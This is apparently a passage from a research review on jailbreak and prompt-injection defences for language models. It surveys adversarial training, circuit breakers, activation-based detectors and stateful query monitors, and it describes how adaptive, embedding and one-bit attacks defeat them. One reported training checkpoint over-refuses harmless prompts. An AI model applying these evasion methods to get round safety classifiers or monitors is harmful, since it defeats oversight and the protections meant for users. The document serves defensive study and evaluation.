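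A better adaptive attack would exploit how predictable the defence is. An attacker could train a substitute model on the altered probabilities, or on the labels alone, and use its gradient. They could also compare points further apart, since the proof gives a weaker guarantee for larger steps. The experiments don't cover either approach or attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. Nor do they cover language models, where the defence would have to alter the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens without spoiling the text.

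The simplest way round the defence is to ignore the scores. The defended classifier gives every image the same label as before, so it makes the same errors. An attack that learns one bit per query, such as whether the label has changed, gets the same information with or without the defence.

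## 2024 to 2026: Language models trained to resist gradient attacks

Defences that rewrite prompts or hide scores leave the language model unchanged. Since 2024, researchers have also retrained models to resist adversarial prompts, and have often tested them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient-guided search for suffixes. If GCG fails on a retrained model, there may be few adversarial prompts left to find, or the training may have masked the gradient. The model may also have learned to resist little besides GCG suffixes, or GCG may have been too weak to succeed in the first place.

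### Training on GCG suffixes

Adversarial training needs attacks on the current model at every step, and a full GCG search is far too slow for that. *HarmBench* introduced a cheaper method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). It keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks, each with a prompt and the opening of a compliant reply, and improves them gradually while the model trains. Each training step works like this:

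1. Pick eight attacks at random from the pool.
2. Run five rounds of GCG on each, using the current model's gradient.
3. Adjust the model's weights to lower the sum of three losses.
4. After every 50 steps, reset a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Two of the losses concern the attacks:

L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

L_toward = −log p(t_refusal | x)

Here x is the prompt with its suffix, t is the compliant opening, and t_refusal is a fixed refusal. The away loss is about 2.3 when the model gives the compliant opening a probability of 90%, and about 0.1 when that probability is 10%. The toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The third loss comes from ordinary training on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

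The researchers applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model, for 500 steps. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The trained model improved less against PAIR and TAP, which reword the request.

GCG never reached a low loss on the R2D2 model, however long it ran. This could mean that no good suffix exists or that the gradient no longer leads to one. R2D2 has the same flaw as one-step adversarial training of image classifiers, since the training loss can fall because the attack has become less effective, even if the model is no more robust. The attacks in its training pool are also weaker than a standard GCG attack, which runs for 500 rounds. Even without resets, each would get only about 111 rounds over the whole training run.

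### A prompt with a different structure

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* tested R2D2 with the hand-written prompt and random search that had worked together on Llama-2. The prompt alone succeeded on 8% of 50 requests, and adding the search raised this only to 12%. The researchers reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts with one particular structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they wrote a prompt that gives the model an example of a harmful reply to imitate. The new prompt succeeded on 90% of requests without any search, and on 100% with random search.

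R2D2's failures look more like a result of narrow training than of gradient masking. Random search uses no gradient, so a misleading gradient can't explain why it gained only four percentage points with the original prompt. The same kind of search helped far more on Llama-2-7B. R2D2 seems to have become harder to attack with suffixes in general, but not with a prompt unlike those in its training. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a loss with many sharp bumps can mislead a search guided by scores as well as one guided by gradients.

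Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*. They trained their own R2D2 version of Mistral 7B and saved copies during training. They attacked the copies with GCG prompts prepared once on a single source model, then with new prompts optimized on each copy. They also tried AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to combine pieces of readable text. To check whether the model had become too cautious, they used XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

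| Training step | Safe prompts refused | Reused GCG prompts | New GCG prompts | New AutoDAN prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 66.4% | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% |
| 500 | 22.8% | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% |

At step 50, the model resisted every attack but refused every safe prompt and gave no useful answer to any of 60 ordinary requests. By step 500, it gave at least a partly helpful answer to 86.7% of these requests, but new GCG prompts succeeded more than half the time. The gradient was informative by then, because prompts optimized on the model itself worked much better than reused ones, whereas reused prompts would normally work better against a model with a masked gradient.

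This version trained only a small set of added weights, which may be why GCG worked so much better on it than on the original. Its remaining robustness seems closely tied to a general tendency to refuse. When Lan and colleagues removed three directions from the activations in one layer of the final model, reused GCG prompts stopped working entirely, but the model also refused 96.8% of safe prompts.

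### Circuit breakers

Andy Zou, who had led the work on GCG, then helped develop a defence that doesn't train on any particular attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that many different prompts can lead a model to the same harmful reply. The defence therefore changes the internal activations that produce such replies, to interrupt the model even if a prompt has got past its refusal training.

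Their method, representation rerouting, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. It uses one set of texts with harmful replies and another with harmless conversations and refusals. For models that already refuse well, the researchers removed the harmful requests from the first set and kept only the replies, because the requests would have triggered a refusal instead of the activations they wanted to change. The losses are

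L_reroute = max(0, cos(r₀(x), r(x)))

L_retain = ‖r₀(y) − r(y)‖₂

where x is a harmful text, y is a harmless one, and r₀ and r are the activations of the original and retrained models. Suppose the original activations for a harmful text are just two numbers, (3, 4). If retraining turns them into (4, 3), the cosine is still 0.96. At (4, −3) the cosine is zero, so the rerouting loss is satisfied and pushes no further. The retain loss meanwhile keeps the activations for harmless text close to the original.

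Training minimizes

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. It begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both losses. After rerouting, a harmful reply may break off or become incoherent.

The table gives attack success rates for models with and without circuit breakers, and for R2D2. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. The average covers ten conditions, some of which are not shown.

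| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

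R2D2 did slightly better against the attack it had trained on, but circuit breakers protected against a much wider range of attacks. They also reduced performance in ordinary use only slightly. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, they lowered Mistral's score from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3's from 8.05 to 8.00, while R2D2 scored 6.00.

Gradient masking can't explain the whole improvement, because prefilling and PAIR don't use the gradient. But the attacks tested were mostly existing ones, and none was designed to get round the rerouting. The most surprising result was the embedding attack's low success, because that attack has far more freedom than one limited to text prompts.

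### Attacks on embeddings

In an embedding-space attack, the attacker replaces some of the prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) with vectors of their own and adjusts them to minimize

−log p(t | q, e₁, …, eₖ)

where q is the harmful request, t is the compliant reply the attacker wants and e₁ to eₖ are the adjustable vectors. The vectors needn't match any real token, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, as with an image. They also hold far more information. Choosing one of 32,000 tokens amounts to about 15 yes-or-no choices, whereas an embedding in Llama-2-7B consists of 4,096 numbers.

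Embedding attacks require white-box access, because a commercial chatbot accepts only text and converts it into embeddings on the company's servers. Developers can also use these attacks in adversarial training, since attacking embeddings takes much less computation than searching over tokens.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted the low success rates because unrestricted attacks on continuous inputs normally succeed every time. They made three changes to the attack, without tuning its settings:

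- They replaced ordinary gradient descent, which had been very sensitive to its step size, with steps that use only the sign of each gradient entry.
- They started from the embeddings of a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's.
- They generated a reply after every five steps, 20 in all for each request, and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

| Attack on circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
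|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| With 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

Part of the final increase comes from counting an attack as successful if any of 20 replies succeeds. If each reply independently had the original 15.7% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 97% of the time. Replies to the same request are not independent, so the real effect would be smaller. Counting any success in 20 is still a reasonable measure for an open model, because an attacker who has the weights can try as often as they like. The other two changes had already raised success above 50% without extra attempts.

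The original attack had worked well on both models before they had circuit breakers, so the defence did make it less effective. But the gradient may not have been masked. Schwinn and Geisler noticed that the attacked model sometimes produced the target words correctly and then continued with a string of x's. In those cases the gradient had led to the target, but the target covered too little of the reply. Masking may still have played a part. Rerouting could have made the gradient smaller, and signed steps would then help because they don't shrink with it. The published results combine the new optimizer with the new starting point, so they don't show how much each contributed.

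Schwinn and Geisler caution that embedding attacks are unrealistically strong as a test of closed models and matter mostly for open ones. They propose using these attacks to check evaluations, because a claim of high robustness against such a powerful attack is suspect. Their attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the result doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than ordinary training. The result doesn't overturn the lower success rates of GCG, PAIR and prefilling either. Testing those rates requires stronger attacks in ordinary text, such as a 2025 attack that uses reinforcement learning.

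### Changing how a model represents a request

Circuit breakers change activations throughout harmful text, including the reply. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, proposed changing only how the model represents the request. Their method, LIRA, uses pairs of prompts. One is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the other is the same kind of request with a bypass, installed by the defender, that makes the model comply. Training minimizes the difference between the model's predictions in the two cases:

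L = average of KL( f₀(b, r) ‖ f(m, r) )

Here b is the refused prompt, r is the refusal, m is the prompt with the bypass, f₀ is the original model and f is the retrained model. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The loss is calculated only over the words of the refusal, and a second loss preserves the model's behaviour on other prompts.

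During training, LIRA blocks the gradients that would directly change how the model processes the reply, so the remaining gradients can only change how the model represents the request. An attacker can still compute the full gradient of the finished model, so the blocking doesn't mask anything from them.

A stronger version, AdLIRA, adds adversarial training inside the model. The middle layers learn to make harmful requests look like refused ones, then the early layers learn to produce new representations that bring back the harmful replies. Alternating these phases trains the middle layers against attacks that were not in the original data.

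Easley and Farquhar tested AdLIRA with an embedding attack and a strengthened version of PEZ, the older attack that rounds its embeddings to real tokens. Their version of PEZ could use 60 tokens and had ten attempts at each request.

| Model and attack | Ordinary safety training | Circuit breakers | AdLIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, PEZ | 57.1% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, limited embedding attack | 95.3% | 93.7% | 49.2% |
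| Llama 3.1 8B, limited embedding attack | 93.8% | 65.6% | 28.1% |

AdLIRA had almost no effect on the models' general knowledge and didn't cause them to refuse harmless requests. But the researchers limited the embedding attack by setting any gradient entry below a threshold (0.000002 for Gemma 2 9B) to zero. They say in an appendix that without this limit, embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". The 49.2% therefore doesn't mean that AdLIRA stops half of all attackers who control the embeddings.

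The limit also makes it hard to rule out masking. Easley and Farquhar intended it to restrict how precisely an attacker could set the embeddings, but it favours any defence that makes gradients smaller. Defensive distillation would have passed such a test easily. The PEZ result is more encouraging, since it concerns real text and the fall is large. But PEZ also depends on the gradient, and Easley and Farquhar did not test attacks that paraphrase the request. A random search guided by the model's scores would help check whether AdLIRA removed the adversarial prompts or only made them harder to find by gradient.

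### Detecting attacks from a model's activations

A defender can also monitor activations without changing the weights. Zou and colleagues tried small classifiers that stop a reply when its activations look harmful. These did almost as well as circuit breakers, but the researchers warned that the attackers in their tests had not tried to fool the classifiers.

JBShield is a more elaborate detector. It calculates how closely a prompt's activations match a "toxic" direction and a "jailbreak" direction, each at a single layer, and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. JBShield's inventors had reported that GCG attacks adapted to the defence never succeeded on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, note that the inventors had not described the attack's loss in detail. They designed their own:

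L = −cos(r, h) + cos²(v, vₜ)

The first term moves the prompt's activations h along r, a direction related to refusal. In the paper's plots, harmless prompts have positive cosines with r and harmful ones have negative cosines, so lowering this term makes a harmful prompt look more like a harmless one. The paper's written definition of r has the opposite sign. The second term lowers the toxic score, where v is the direction JBShield computes for the prompt and vₜ is JBShield's toxic direction.

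The attack brought the toxic score below its threshold but left the jailbreak score above its own. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so it let the prompts through. The reported success rate of 53.4% counts only the 88 requests out of 100 for which the search produced a suffix, so the attack succeeded on about 47 of the 100. Lowering the toxic score alone also succeeded on 47 requests (50% of 94), so the extra term for refusal did not increase the total number of successes. JBShield can also alter activations to steer the model towards a refusal, which reduced the reported rate to 30.7%. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated the detector with different numbers of examples, the attack's reported success ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

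The attacker could easily differentiate JBShield's scores once the loss included them, so masking did not cause the earlier 0%, which probably reflected a poorly designed attack.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It compares these with the numbers for ordinary harmless and harmful prompts using the Mahalanobis distance:

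d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of 15 numbers, μ is its average over one group of ordinary prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together in that group. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. It lets ordinary harmful requests through because the model should refuse them itself.

With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts by mistake, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. It caught 88% of standard GCG prompts and 58% of prompts from PAIR, while JBShield caught 98% and 77%. Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many rounds as the attack on JBShield.

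Derya and Sunar attribute this robustness to a conflict between suppressing refusal and looking harmless. That explanation is doubtful, because in their loss both aims push the cosine towards the values of harmless prompts. They also report that every prompt that evaded RTV also got past the model's refusal, which suggests that the aims are compatible. The attack may just have needed a better search, since most runs used nearly all of their 600 rounds. They did not test embedding attacks, which other researchers have used to beat detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance.

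### Which warning signs carry over to text

The five warning signs of gradient masking depend on gradient attacks working well against undefended models. They usually do for images but not for text. When Easley and Farquhar ran the standard *HarmBench* attacks on Gemma 2 2B with only its ordinary safety training, GCG succeeded about 2% of the time. Someone who got this result on a newly defended model might have suspected masking or concluded that the defence was very robust. PEZ also succeeded about 2% of the time with standard settings, although a much longer and better-tuned version reached 57.1% on the larger Gemma model.

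This makes it much weaker evidence of gradient masking when a black-box attack beats a white-box one. On the ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* lists a 54% success rate for GCG, far below the rate for its own random-search attack. GCG did worse because it used the gradient poorly and the other attack had a better prompt, not because the gradient was masked.

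Loosening the limit on an attack doesn't always make it more successful in text. Jain and colleagues, for example, found that a shorter suffix worked better. Random or hand-written prompts that succeed where GCG fails are weak evidence of masking unless GCG could have found them. The prompt that beat R2D2 had a structure that a suffix-only search could not produce.

The comparison between short and long attacks carries over better to language models if it uses the loss instead of the success rate. More rounds of search should lower the loss, but a lower loss need not mean more jailbreaks. For example, the embedding attacks on circuit breakers produced the target words followed by x's.

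The most useful test for gradient masking in language models is whether an attack succeeds when it can change the embeddings without limit. It should always succeed, though this isn't guaranteed, since a model that produces only gibberish would never give a harmful reply. The attacks by Schwinn and Geisler succeeded every time on all five models they tested, so a much lower rate is a good reason to examine the attack. The test can't show whether a model resists ordinary text, because unlimited attacks succeed even on models with very different success rates under text attacks.

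Other experiments can help to distinguish between the possible reasons for a failed gradient attack:

| Possible reason | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Masked gradient | Run the same search with and without the gradient | The gradient helps on the original model but not on the defended one |
| Weak optimization | Change the optimizer, starting point or number of attempts | Success rises sharply although the model is the same |
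| Narrow training | Use a prompt with a different structure | It succeeds with little or no search |
| Refusal of almost everything | Ask harmless questions | The model refuses these too |

A test for gradient masking has to compare gradient-guided search with random search while keeping everything else the same, including the prompt, the starting suffix and the number of candidates tested. Sitawarin and colleagues made this kind of comparison on Llama-2-7B and found that the gradient gave a moderate advantage. Repeating the test on a model before and after adding circuit breakers or AdLIRA would show whether that advantage disappears. The result would be informative only if random search still found some successful prompts, because the gradient can't help if no successful prompts exist.

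## 2025 to 2026: Strong attacks without gradients on recent defences

Until 2025, researchers mostly broke defences for language models one or two at a time, each team with its own attack. In October of that year, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They got past all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time, and used a gradient against only one.

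### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The defences fall into four groups:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text, and RPO adds an instruction that its inventors had optimized to prevent harmful replies.
- Three retrain the model. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations behind harmful replies, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to ignore instructions in outside text.
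- Four are filters that look for signs of an attack: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a hidden key while it reads the suspicious text, and treats a failure as a sign of attack. MELON runs the system again with a hidden substitute for the user's task, and looks for actions that occur in both runs.

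RPO and circuit breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and most of the other defences are meant to stop prompt injections. Many of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model agent uses tools such as email and a calendar, and some of the material it reads contains planted instructions.

Nasr and colleagues considered attackers with white-box, score and output-only access. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken and not how much work it would take. All their attacks repeat the same four steps:

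1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score each candidate by trying it on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update whatever produces the proposals, and start again.

In Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient helps only with the first step, so another source of good proposals can take its place.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes the prompts and learns from its results. It gets five tries in each session and sees the target's reply and a score after each one. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each attack, then adjusted the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. In the search attack, the weights stay fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, a second model rates the results from 1 to 10, and a genetic algorithm keeps a varied pool of the best ones. Unlike a plain "failed", the ratings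 show which failed attempts came closest to succeeding.

The fourth kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, where they wrote their own injections and watched the agent's reasoning and actions in response.

### Results beside the earlier figures

Circuit breakers had reported average attack success rates of 9.8% on one model and 3.8% on another, but the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of requests. MetaSecAlign's reported rate of 2% rose to 96% under the search attack. StruQ failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel had been reported to miss almost no attacks, but reinforcement learning got past it every time, and the target then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and GCG 96%.

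The researchers tested the other seven defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table compares the search attack with a fixed injection from the benchmark. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
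| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard made little difference here against injections that a search had adapted to the filter, although an earlier version had stopped every random-search jailbreak in the tests by Chu and colleagues.

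The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even without a defence, so every defence would have looked perfect in a test that used only that attack. Under the search attack, Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor each lowered the success rate by about 20 to 30 percentage points. Some of that may be chance, since results varied a lot between runs and each scenario was run only once. Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel runs would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini too.

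The attack on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Without that knowledge, the search succeeded on 76% of scenarios with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. With a full description of MELON, the attacking model learned to write injections that took effect only in the real run, and the rate rose to 95%.

Automated attackers also exploit flaws in the scoring. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to earn high scores by repeating the target phrase many times, which works because of a general tendency of language models and reveals little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK* that identical replies can receive different success rates depending on what the automatic judge is told about the request. Small differences between studies therefore mean little,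 but a rise from 2% to 96% is too large to explain this way.

Later work found the same pattern with other attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones against every type of defence tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Human attackers and automated search

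Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. On each scenario, at least one person succeeded, so the participants' combined success rate was 100%.

This comparison favours the humans, because it sets one run of the search against as many as several hundred people. If each person had a 5% chance of solving a scenario, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 100 independent people solved it. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best solved 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two solved fewer than the search. The search therefore seems about as good as a strong individual but less varied than a crowd.

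In the contest, the share of individual submissions that worked fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, an attacker needs about 9 attempts on average without MELON and 250 with it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may not have caused the rise, because prizes for the shortest working prompt encouraged people to resubmit trimmed versions of prompts that already worked.

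A year later, automated attackers seem to have overtaken at least the existing human-written injections. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that injections from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These prompts were reused, so the figure doesn't show what the same people could do if they wrote new ones.

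Kurakin and his colleagues at Google DeepMind then built an attacker from 16 agents that share notes and their best results. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attack succeeded on 34 of 100 scenarios. Within 150 queries, Argon succeeded on 13 scenarios, while the older and weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on none against the same target. A defence can therefore become weaker without changing, because attackers get better models. The goals were arbitrary and usually harmless actions, such as logging a blood-pressure reading, and Google's protections outside the model were switched off. A real attack with an obviously harmful goal might succeed less often.

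### What follows for hidden gradients

All 12 defences failed against at least one attack that never computed the defended model's gradient. Masking the gradient or keeping the weights secret would not have stopped these attacks.

Although the automated attacks did not use gradients, some used scores from the model or filter. The reinforcement-learning attacks used the probability that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen words, and the search attacks on the four filters used each filter's confidence score. Only the searches against Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, MetaSecAlign and MELON relied solely on the agent's replies and actions. Hiding scores might have slowed the other automated attacks, though people in the contest got past filters without seeing any scores.

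Nasr and colleagues' results don't show that the 12 defences failed because they masked gradients. They ran GCG only on RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning, so there is no sign of masking there. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching only add text to the prompt, and anyone with the weights can still differentiate the model. The researchers attribute the retrained models' failure to training on a fixed set of attacks, which taught the models too little about new ones. The filters missed injections that looked like ordinary office messages. The researchers didn't test for masking by comparing searches with and without the gradient.

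They mostly avoided gradients because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared two attacks on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters and no special defence. The gradient attack GCG succeeded on 24.1% of AgentDojo tasks, and the rewriting attack TAP succeeded on 45.2%. Hofer et al. attribute the gap to unstable optimization in GCG. But TAP also had GPT-5 to write its injections, so the comparison shows that a capable language model can make better proposals than a token-by-token search, not that gradients are useless. A future attack might combine gradients with a language model's proposals.

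Nasr and colleagues left out one type of defence because their attack could rarely succeed against it. In a plan-then-execute system such as CaMeL, the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add an action to the plan. This protection works equally well whether or not the attacker has the gradient. Its drawback is that many useful tasks require an agent to read something before it knows what to do.

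### One bit per query

A filter that reveals only whether it blocked a query gives an attacker the least information. As in the rounding example, a reply of "blocked" doesn't show the attacker which direction to try next. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, announced an automated attack that overcomes this problem. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) describe the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* but withhold the prompts they found and parts of the method.

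The researchers attacked two deployed systems that block questions about biological weapons and similar dangers. These were Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, in the version that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. People had earlier spent about 3,700 hours trying to break a version of the Anthropic system and had found only one universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different questions.

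| System | Queries | Cost | Average score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with extra prompting |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% |

The score measures how many of the expected technical details the replies contained, excluding empty replies. It was 0% on both systems before the attack. Each attack was universal, although the search used very few questions. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had achieved this on their systems without starting from human-written prompts.

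The attack got past only the classifiers, so Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak that people had already found to stop the underlying models from refusing. The attack also took months to develop. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

Davies and colleagues report the total number of queries but not how many the classifiers flagged, saying only that the number was large. Their accounts were exempt from bans, and they expect that an ordinary customer with so many flags would have lost access. Their main advice is therefore that companies should also look for suspicious patterns across many queries and combine several layers of protection, because even a better classifier may fail if it judges each query on its own.

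### Making the search visible

The best argument for keeping weights secret is that anyone attacking a hosted model has to send queries to its owner, who can count them, compare them and close the account. Someone who has downloaded a model can attack it in private for as long as they like.

Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, whereas TAP, which queried GPT-5 directly, succeeded about 5% of the time. They conclude that the need to query the target is still a meaningful barrier. That argument requires that attackers can't prepare a prompt on an open model instead. Larger open models might make better substitutes, though, and readable prompts from smaller ones have transferred to some recent closed models.

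Limiting queries helps most when the model is already hard to attack. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 87% of the attacks by Kurakin and colleagues when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when it had the full 320, so a limit of 150 would have prevented more than half of the successful attacks. The open model Kimi K3 withstood only 5% even at the lower limit. Hiding the target's written reasoning also helped a little. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Argon withstood 92% of attacks with its reasoning visible and 100% with it hidden.

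Account bans could make a long search much harder. If a company closes an account after 20 flags, and its classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries in an attack, the attacker would need 16,500 accounts. A determined attacker may get many accounts, however, and *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger checks on identity or payment to make throwaway accounts harder to open. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper about copying models, notes that companies report attackers working from many accounts in different places. It adds that existing monitoring across queries probably detects such attacks only afterwards.

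Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested monitoring that doesn't depend on accounts at all. Their monitor adds three steps to an ordinary classifier:

1. Convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group it with similar queries from any user.
2. When a group reaches five queries, have a second language model read a sample and decide whether the group is an attack.
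3. If it is, block every later query that falls into the group.

Once the monitor blocks a group, the attacker gets the same answer to every similar query and can't learn anything more. The table shows how often attacks found a prompt that got one of 35 harmful requests past the defence. The last two columns are for attacks that the researchers adapted to the monitor.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With monitor | Adapted to avoid grouping | Adapted to mislead the second model |
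|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit attack | 77% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The monitor was very effective against existing attacks but nearly useless against new ones. One method added varied harmless text to the queries so that they looked unrelated and would not be grouped. The other misled the second model with text prepared on a substitute for it. Neither method required a gradient from the defender's system. The attacker also didn't need an exact copy of the software that groups queries. The first method still succeeded at least 89% of the time when the attacker predicted the groups with different software, just as a rough substitute had been enough to attack the image classifiers of 2016.

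The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the classifier alone. An attacker could make this worse by mixing harmful requests with a popular topic until the monitor blocked the topic for everyone. With 250 such queries, or 0.1% of the traffic, Sabolić and colleagues raised the share of harmless queries blocked by 5.2 percentage points.

They built the classifier and the monitor by giving written instructions to general-purpose models. A company that trains classifiers for the task, and can also see payment details and locations, might do better. The researchers still consider this kind of monitoring promising, but their results give no reason to rely on a monitor that nobody has attacked adaptively.

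### How the developers responded

Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced the one-bit attack and, according to the UK AI Security Institute, developed measures against it. Davies and colleagues summarize Anthropic's early tests, which suggest that classifiers based on the model's internal activations may be harder to attack this way than classifiers that read text. Training on successful attack prompts may also help a classifier recognize new ones.

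Anthropic also found that switching at random between two similar classifiers may help, even if each is vulnerable alone. Like the random defences for images, this makes each answer less reliable for guiding an attack, but an attacker can repeat queries or look for a prompt that works on both classifiers. Switching probably increases the number of queries an attacker needs, which is useful mainly if the company is also watching for them.

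In January 2026, Anthropic introduced a new generation of its classifiers. One change was to judge each reply together with its prompt. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this more than halved successful jailbreak attempts by human testers but required 50% more computation. A lighter first-stage classifier then helped reduce that overhead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours on the new system without finding a universal jailbreak. This result is encouraging, but the previous generation had also done well against human testers before an automated attack beat it.

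*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learns by playing against the models it attacks. OpenAI used it in training to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection. This addresses the main criticism that Nasr and colleagues made of retrained models, because the attacks change as the defended model improves. The attacking model had less training on jailbreaks and multi-message attacks, so its benefits may be smaller there.

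### Is an expensive attack a safe one, once queries count?

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with a good cipher, which no existing technology could supply enough computation to break. But they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours. This standard is stricter than the one Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023, when they argued that greatly increasing the computation an attacker needs was valuable in itself.

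The stricter view seems right for open models, because anyone can rent the processors, the model's owner never finds out, and better algorithms keep reducing the time required. The one-bit attacks cost $330 and $210, so expense alone would not protect hosted models either.

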